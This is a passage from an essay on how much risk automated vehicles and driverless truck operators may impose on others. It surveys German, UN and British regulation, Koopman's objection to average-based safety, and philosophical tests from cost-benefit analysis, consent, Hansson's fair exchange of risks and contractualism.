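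But the German regulation also sets a numerical limit on risk, which the other rules mostly lack. At intersections, a vehicle must stay at least three seconds from a collision, assuming nobody changes speed or direction. At 50 km/h that is about 42 metres. A manufacturer may use a smaller margin only after a systematic safety evaluation. An operator can't reduce the margin to make quicker turns just because its overall crash record is good. An inspector can check the margin on a test track in an afternoon.

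The UN Economic Commission for Europe, through which governments agree on common vehicle standards, developed a regulation on automated driving systems that could bring many countries' rules closer together. In June 2026 it was still awaiting adoption, and the Department for Transport expected it to take effect in early 2027 if governments approved it. Its general concept is that a vehicle would have to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers would also have to run a safety management system, submit a structured safety case, and monitor and report on their vehicles in use.

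That is considerably more than the voluntary American self-assessment, but the regulation still wouldn't specify how an operator should use any safety beyond the minimum. Nolte and colleagues think this flexibility is necessary because a vehicle that avoided every risk would hardly move. They want developers to record their reasons for each compromise between safety and mobility, which would at least let an investigator find out who chose a shorter following distance and why.

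### Koopman's objection to averages

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, agrees that automated vehicles should be no more dangerous than human drivers on average, but he objects to judging safety by the average alone. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that automated cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a car that was speeding and had run a red light. He doubts the public would celebrate the 30,000 lives saved.

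The example is deliberately extreme and combines three things people object to: the victims are children, the risk has shifted to them from others, and the cars broke the law. Another of his examples isolates the shift in risk, in this case from passengers to pedestrians. Suppose robotaxis never killed a passenger but tripled the number of pedestrian deaths, which stood at 7,522 in 2022. If nobody else died, the total would be about 22,600, or 44 percent fewer than now.

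An average can also hide negligence. Koopman and Widen point out that courts judge what a driver did in the particular case, so someone who has driven perfectly for 40 years is still guilty if he runs a red light drunk and causes a crash. They argue that a company shouldn't be excused for running a red light either, even if its software halves the death rate. Waymo's injury figures also don't reflect negligent driving that hurt nobody, such as when its cars drove past stopped school buses.

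For an operator choosing between speed and safety, their most useful example is what they call a risk subsidy. A new car with automatic emergency braking could be much safer than the older cars around it. If the company then adds driving software that is worse than a human at the wheel of the same car, but the combination is still safer than the average vehicle on the road, it passes the test even though the software cancels part of the safety gained from the brakes. A company could do the same deliberately by fitting better sensors and then shortening the following distance.

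Koopman would replace the single average with several requirements, and good results on one couldn't make up for failure on another. A vehicle should be at least as safe as human drivers overall, put no identifiable group in substantially more danger, obey traffic law unless there is good reason not to, and never drive in a way for which a human driver would lose their licence.

This has some precedent in official practice. In the late 1990s, the average Briton's yearly risk of dying from a gas accident was about 1 in 1.5 million, below the level that HSE treats as broadly acceptable. HSE acted anyway, because some landlords were putting their tenants at risk to save the cost of simple safety checks. The low national average did not excuse those landlords. Britain's draft principle on groups of road users applies a similar idea to vehicles.

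### Whether extra tests cost lives

The standard reply is that every extra requirement delays vehicles that would already save lives. The best-known version is RAND's comparison of introducing the vehicles early and late. The Department for Transport used similar reasoning when it decided against a standard higher than that of a careful and competent driver, though it didn't estimate how long the delay would be or how many lives would be lost.

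The strength of this reply depends on what the extra test involves. Proving statistically that a vehicle is no more dangerous to each group of people takes a very long time. Pedestrians account for about a fifth of American road deaths, so a test based on their deaths alone would need about five times as many miles as one based on all deaths. Reliably detecting a 10 percent change in pedestrian deaths would take more than 250 billion miles. A similar test for children getting off school buses would be practically impossible. If regulators demanded this kind of proof before launch, the vehicles would never reach the road, and RAND's objection would be right.

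Tests of behaviour are much quicker. A company can find out on a track whether its car stops for a school bus. A requirement to obey red lights or keep a three-second margin need not delay a competent developer for long. Regulators can ask for such tests before launch, then watch for shifts in risk between groups once the cars have driven enough miles to detect them.

Koopman's school-zone example is also a false choice if read as a vote between 40,000 deaths and 10,000. A company whose cars ran red lights in school zones could slow them down there, or keep them away until it fixed the fault, and still save most of the 30,000 lives.

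HSE's guidance suggests who should judge whether a safety measure would push customers toward a more dangerous alternative. Under the guidance, a railway company need not consider whether raising fares to pay for safety would lead passengers to travel by car, which is more dangerous, because the company can't control or reliably predict what they will do. Government can properly consider this. By the same reasoning, if a robotaxi company wants its cars to drive more assertively and argues that impatient customers would otherwise go back to driving themselves, it should first have to persuade a public authority with evidence.

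## Ethical tests for imposing risk on others

Official standards limit how much danger a company may create for other people, but they seldom explain what entitles it to create any. Philosophers disagree about whether the test for this should depend on the total harm, the consent of the people exposed, what those people get in return, or who makes the decision and how.

Two cases show the differences. In one, the driver who left the warehouse at 12:30 covers his 520 miles at 75 mph instead of 65 and saves 64 minutes. In the other, an operator sets 200 driverless trucks to cruise at 75 mph instead of 65, which saves about 92,000 hours a year. If the higher speed doubles the risk of a fatal crash in both cases, which is slightly more than the fourth-power rule of thumb implies, the driver adds about one chance in 110,000 of a fatal crash. The operator adds about 0.8 fatal crashes a year, because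 its trucks cover the equivalent of 86,500 of the driver's trips.

### Adding up gains and harms

Cost-benefit analysis permits a risk if the total benefits exceed the total expected harm, regardless of who benefits and who is harmed. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the best argument for it, with seat belts as the example. If a region expects 300 road deaths a year with compulsory belts and 400 with optional ones, making them compulsory will save about 100 people a year, because chance largely evens out over so many accidents. A regulator who always chooses the option with less expected harm can therefore be fairly sure that less harm will actually occur.

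The argument is weaker for a single decision. The late driver will almost certainly kill nobody tonight at either speed. But a legislature setting a speed limit can do the calculation for all drivers at once, and then the averages matter. Even the fleet of 200 trucks is small for this purpose. It has a 45 percent chance of going one year without any of the extra fatal crashes, but practically no chance of going ten years without one.

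If an hour of a truck's time is worth $100, each fatal crash kills one person, and fuel and injuries are ignored, both cases break even when preventing a death is worth about $11.5 million. An analyst who values a life at more than that must reject both, and one who values it at less must allow both. Under this test, the driver and the operator differ only in scale.

Hansson objects that the calculation leaves out who bears the harm. He imagines a factory gas leak in which the manager can either send in a repairman, who has a 90 percent chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 chance each of dying. The first option means 0.9 expected deaths and the second means ten, so the calculation favours sending the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him. Refusing would lead to about nine more deaths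 on average, which is a large loss to accept for the sake of fairness. In the trucking cases, by contrast, a few motorists lose their lives so that many customers can have their goods an hour sooner, and with enough customers the calculation will always favour faster delivery.

### Asking the people exposed

Consent would avoid this problem if people could give it. A patient who agrees to a risky operation can't complain that the surgeon exposed her to the risk, even if it goes badly. Robert Nozick, a philosopher who defended strong individual rights, asked how small a chance of harm must be before imposing it stops violating anyone's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) points out that if imposing even the smallest chance of harm violates rights, any resident of a town could veto everyone else's driving.

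A probability threshold would avoid the vetoes but is hard to justify. Nozick observed that in the tradition he was discussing, stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. A theory that counts any harm, however small, as a violation gives no obvious basis for choosing a probability below which a risk is acceptable.

By a strict consent test, the driver and the operator both act wrongly at 75 mph, but they would also act wrongly at 65, since no motorist agreed to that either. By using the road, people partly consent to the dangers they know about. But a motorist can't consent to a speed setting he has never heard of, and many people have no practical way to avoid the interstate. The driver of a human-driven truck at least chooses some of the danger he faces himself, while none of the people endangered by a driverless truck chose its speed.

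Other philosophers ask what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. John Harsanyi assumed that they would think themselves equally likely to end up as anyone, and so would choose the arrangement with the best average result. For truck speeds, that leads back to something like cost-benefit analysis. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. The worst position on a road is to die there, so his rule would favour 65 mph over 75, and even lower speeds over 65. But Rawls meant the rule for the basic structure of a society, not for traffic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that either thought experiment helps with real risks, because real people know who they are and face quite different uncertainties.

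### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to have other people expose you to danger, and asks when that right may give way. He reaches his answer, which he first published in 2003, by repairing a series of simpler rules:

1. **A greater benefit to anyone justifies a risk.** This is cost-benefit analysis again, and it lets some people exploit others.
2. **Only a greater benefit to the exposed person justifies a risk.** This would end road traffic, because a stranger's trip does nothing for the pedestrians he passes.
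3. **People may also exchange the same risk.** If you may drive near me, I may drive near you, and we both gain.
4. **People may exchange different risks.** Someone who lives beside one factory may use the products of another, whose neighbours use the products of the first.
5. **Everyone must get a fair share of the advantages.** Without this condition, a society could give all its dangerous work to a lower class that was barely better off than it would be outside society.

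The final rule allows exposing a person to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

The speeding truck driver probably fails this test. Motorists gain from a system in which trucks deliver their goods and everyone keeps to the same limits, but by speeding he takes an advantage that the system denies to others. A loaded truck also endangers a car far more than the car endangers the truck, so the exchange of risk is uneven at any speed. This weakens his defense that he imposes no more risk than he accepts when the rest of the traffic is also doing 75.

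The test also protects the driver. He does dangerous work for customers who wait safely at either end of the trip, and he may have been paid little or nothing for his long morning at the dock. This arrangement is uncomfortably close to the unequal society in the fifth step. The warehouse and the carrier therefore bear some blame even before he reaches the interstate.

Motorists and the operator don't exchange driving risks as two drivers do, because no motorist can endanger a company by driving near its trucks. The trucks therefore have to benefit motorists in some other way, such as cheaper goods or safer driving. If driverless trucks crash less at 75 mph than human drivers do, motorists are better off than they were with human drivers, but worse off than they would be with the same trucks at 65. Hansson calls his rule preliminary and doesn't settle which comparison counts, though his fairness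 condition favours the second. An operator whose trucks no longer have to stop for a ten-hour rest can share some of that gain with motorists by lowering the trucks' speed.

### Prospects or outcomes

Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, a general principle for how people behave is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it. The test compares individuals' objections one at a time, without adding them up. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) gives an example in which killing one man would spare ten million people slight discomfort. Cost-benefit analysis could justify killing him if enough people benefited, but contractualism forbids it because his objection is far stronger than any one of theirs.

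Risk makes this comparison harder because nobody knows beforehand who will be hurt. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge each person's prospects in advance (*ex ante*) or the harm that somebody will foreseeably suffer (*ex post*). Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the dispute with a case from the philosopher Johann Frick in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines.

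| | Result | Strongest objection beforehand | Strongest objection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | Certain paralysis of a leg | Paralysis of a leg |
| Vaccine 2 | Each child has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying | 1 in 1,000 chance of death | Death |
| Vaccine 3 | 1,000 children, known in advance, die | Certain death | Death |

Someone who judges by outcomes chooses Vaccine 1, because a death is worse than a paralysed leg. Frick judges by prospects and chooses Vaccine 2. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 and a life with a paralysed leg is worth 8. A parent with one child would compare the certain 8 from Vaccine 1 with the 99.9 percent chance of 10 from Vaccine 2, which is worth 9.99, and pick Vaccine 2, as would every other parent. If the choice is best for each child, it seems perverse to reject it on behalf of all of them. According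 to Rüger, Scanlon first judged by outcomes, then changed his position and credited Frick.

Rüger replies that this view gives ignorance too much moral weight. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes, who offers a choice between killing the one hostage in a weak box and permanently disfiguring the other 25, reducing the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see who is in the weak box, contractualists agree that she should live. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. Killing the hostage in that box then gives everyone an expected value of 9.62, against 9.52 for disfiguring the others, so judging by prospects favours killing her. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should make it right to kill her.

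This matters for software because a fault can endanger particular people long before anyone knows who they are. Uber's test car could not predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, so people who crossed there faced much more danger than average. If only known prospects count, the less a company finds out, the more easily it can justify its software. Frick partly avoids this problem by excusing ignorance only when learning more would take more effort than one can reasonably expect. Simulating a pedestrian who crosses mid-block takes little effort, so he would have no reason to excuse Uber.

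Judging by prospects is surprisingly favorable to the speeding driver. Suppose a principle let every truck do 75 mph, and deaths in other vehicles doubled from about 2,800 a year to 5,600. Each American's yearly risk of death would rise by about 8 in a million, while a driver who covers 87,000 miles a year would save 178 hours. Losing those hours is a heavier burden than bearing the added risk, so if the driver thinks the time is worth the extra danger to himself, his objection to a slower limit is the stronger one. The principle would pass even though about 2,800 more people would die each year, because contractualists don't add up the motorists' objections.

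The operator has a weaker claim, because no individual loses 178 hours if its trucks slow down. Many shareholders and customers share the $9.2 million cost. If a million motorists share the extra danger, each faces an additional yearly risk of 0.8 in a million. If a million people also share the cost, each loses $9.20 and the comparison is close. If 100 million share it, each loses 9 cents and the motorists have a much stronger claim.

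If actions are judged by their outcomes, both the driver and the operator act wrongly, since no saving of time can outweigh a death. But they would also act wrongly at 65 mph, or at any speed that still kills someone. Endörfer narrows the test to foreseeable harm, roughly the point at which one victim is expected. He describes this as near certainty, but if many people each face a small independent risk and the expected number of victims is one, the chance of at least one victim is only about 63 percent. The faster fleet adds 0.8 expected deaths in its first year and passes the threshold in its second, so an operator might argue that each year should be judged separately. The driver might argue that his single trip should be judged alone. Neither argument works well, because contractualists judge the general principle, and letting every late driver speed would foreseeably kill people.

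Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes a compromise that counts both the harm people suffer and the risks they have to live under. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* keeps the focus on prospects but discounts an objection by the objective chance of harm rather than the chance based on what the decider knows. On that view, a company could not strengthen its case by failing to look for a fault. Both proposals address a real weakness, but choosing a speed using either would still require a further judgement.

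### What the victims are owed

Compensation can make the outcome-based view less strict. Endörfer discusses an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from an aeroplane. If $500,000 would fully make up for the injury, and each of the ten million people under the flight paths has a one in a million chance of suffering it, an airline could pay each victim $500,000 afterwards or pay everyone 50 cents in advance. The two offers have the same expected value, so someone who judges only by prospects and is neutral about risk has no reason to prefer paying the victims afterwards. But it would be callous to tell the injured farmer that he has already had his 50 cents. A defender of prospects can reply that most people are risk-averse and would want insurance. Endörfer answers that a somewhat larger advance payment would persuade them to accept it, and that the farmer would still have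 a claim after the accident.

The operator may be better able than the driver to compensate victims. A small carrier with minimal insurance often can't fully compensate the victims of a fatal crash, while a company with over a billion dollars in cash can. But no payment leaves a dead person as well off as before, so compensation can help justify a setting that causes more injuries, though it does much less to justify one that causes more deaths.

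### Deciders, beneficiaries and people in danger

None of these tests gives much weight to who makes the decision. In 2007 Hélène Hermansson and Sven Ove Hansson proposed a model that does, using seven questions about the relationships between those who decide about a risk, those exposed to it and those who benefit from it. They illustrated the model with examples from railways. Hansson later built on the same idea in a method for finding troubling combinations of these roles.

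A mountaineer who climbs alone makes the decision, gets the benefit and faces the danger, so other people have little reason to interfere. Someone who decides and benefits but faces no danger has a conflict of interest. Someone who is in danger but neither decides nor benefits has to rely on others for protection.

| | Decides the speed | In physical danger | Gains from higher speed |
|---|---|---|---|
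| Driver paid by the mile | Yes, under pressure | Yes | Yes |
| His carrier | Partly | No | Yes |
| Operator of driverless trucks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Customer | Partly, through deadlines | No | Yes |
| Other road users | No | Yes | Hardly |

The driver's three roles overlap, which restrains him a little. He would be in any crash, and he can see the fog or feel how tired he is. He can also refuse a trip or park early, though he may lose money or his job. An operator's staff can refuse to approve a setting, but they are not on the road when the weather gets worse.

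However, sharing the danger doesn't make the driver's choice legitimate, any more than it does a drunk driver's. Drivers like him account for only about 15 percent of the deaths in such crashes, and the weight that protects them endangers everyone else. His exposure gives him a useful motive to be careful, but other road users can't question him or check his decision.

An operator is easier to hold to account than many independent drivers. Police have to catch 200 speeding drivers one at a time, but a regulator with the right powers can order one company to change one setting. It can also inspect that setting in advance, as Cooper and Levy want, and check the recordings afterwards. When Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses, the authorities knew which company to pursue. But accountability still depends on the authorities using these powers. The company that set the braking delay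 on the car that killed Elaine Herzberg was known, yet prosecutors charged only the safety driver.

### Choosing between options

Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues treated acceptable risk as a decision problem in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and developed the argument in the book *Acceptable risk* (1981). They argue that people accept options that carry risks, rather than risks on their own, and that whether they should accept an option depends on the alternatives. A patient might take a drug with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing her if the disease is deadly, but refuse it if a safer drug works as well. No single number can therefore define acceptable risk for every purpose, and it matters a great deal who draws up the list of options.

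At half past twelve, the driver can speed, break the hours rules or lose ten hours. Speeding may be the least bad of these options for him, because others have already removed the better ones. The same speed would be hard to excuse if the receiver would take the load at 8:30 and the law let him drive until then.

The operator chooses which options to compare. Driverless trucks at 75 mph may look like an obvious improvement over tired human drivers, but if the operator compares them with the same trucks at 65 mph, it has to explain why saving an hour is worth the extra deaths. A fair procedure would let people outside the company add options as well as comment on the one the company prefers.

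Other writers reach similar conclusions from ethics. Hermansson (2005) contrasts the standard weighing of costs and benefits with a model of inviolable rights and a model of fair procedure, and considers fair procedure the most promising. Jonker, in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, argues that the people affected by a risky decision should take part in it. He is writing about economic development, where investors often choose risks for poorer communities, but the principle fits motorists too. Neither the driver nor the operator gives motorists a part in the decision. The driver can hardly consult anyone on the interstate, so the public has to take part earlier, when governments set speed limits and hours rules. The operator, however, has months to consult people before it changes a setting.

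But public decisions can go badly wrong. In the failed American attempt to require speed limiters, opponents dominated the public comments. Independent drivers were well organised, unlike the people their trucks endanger. Members of the public may also know little about braking distances, and their survey answers about risk can be inconsistent. A bad procedure could keep useful trucks off the road for years, or give a well-connected company the rule it wanted.

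These are serious objections to leaving every setting to a public hearing, but they aren't reasons to leave the choice to the company. Although an operator decides quickly and knows its trucks well, it also has more to gain from speed than any lobbyist. Some of the problems can be partly fixed. A regulator could let companies make their trucks more cautious immediately and require approval only when they loosen a setting. This has limits, because caution can also cause harm, as it did when Waymo's cars blocked intersections during a power cut. The regulator could also pay a randomly chosen panel of road users to hear from engineers, which would give a voice to people with no association to represent them.

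### Motorists never agreed to the old risks either

Someone could object that driverless trucks take nothing away from the public. Motorists never consented to share the road with human drivers who were hurrying to make up for warehouse delays. Carriers already constrained those drivers by setting their pay and schedules, and often by capping speeds across a whole fleet. If nobody complained then that carriers had too much power over other people's safety, it seems odd to complain now, when the driving may be about to improve.

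Both claims about the past are right, so nobody can defend the old arrangement by saying that motorists chose it. But imposing one risk without consent doesn't give anybody permission to impose another. The objection also overlooks the effect of removing drivers. Carriers used to put pressure on thousands of drivers, some of whom gave in while others slowed down or parked. If an operator sets the speed too high, all of its trucks are too fast at once, and there is nobody on board with a reason to disobey.

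The operator also knows more about the harm its choice will cause. The late driver can honestly expect to hurt nobody, and he will almost certainly be right. Suppose a company ran 10,000 driverless trucks, each covering 225,000 miles a year like the 200 in the example. If a higher speed doubled its fatal crashes, there would be about 40 more a year, and the company could predict this before changing the setting. It could not call the deaths unforeseeable, even though it would not know who the victims would be. That makes its decision harder to excuse than the driver's, even if each truck adds the same risk per mile as he does.

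The history of trucking is therefore a reason to scrutinise carriers with human drivers more closely rather than operators less. A carrier that schedules a driver for 520 miles after a morning waiting at the dock, and pays little for the wait, has also made a decision about other people's safety. Its schedules and pay rates are written down, and a regulator with the power to demand them could read them as easily as a speed setting.
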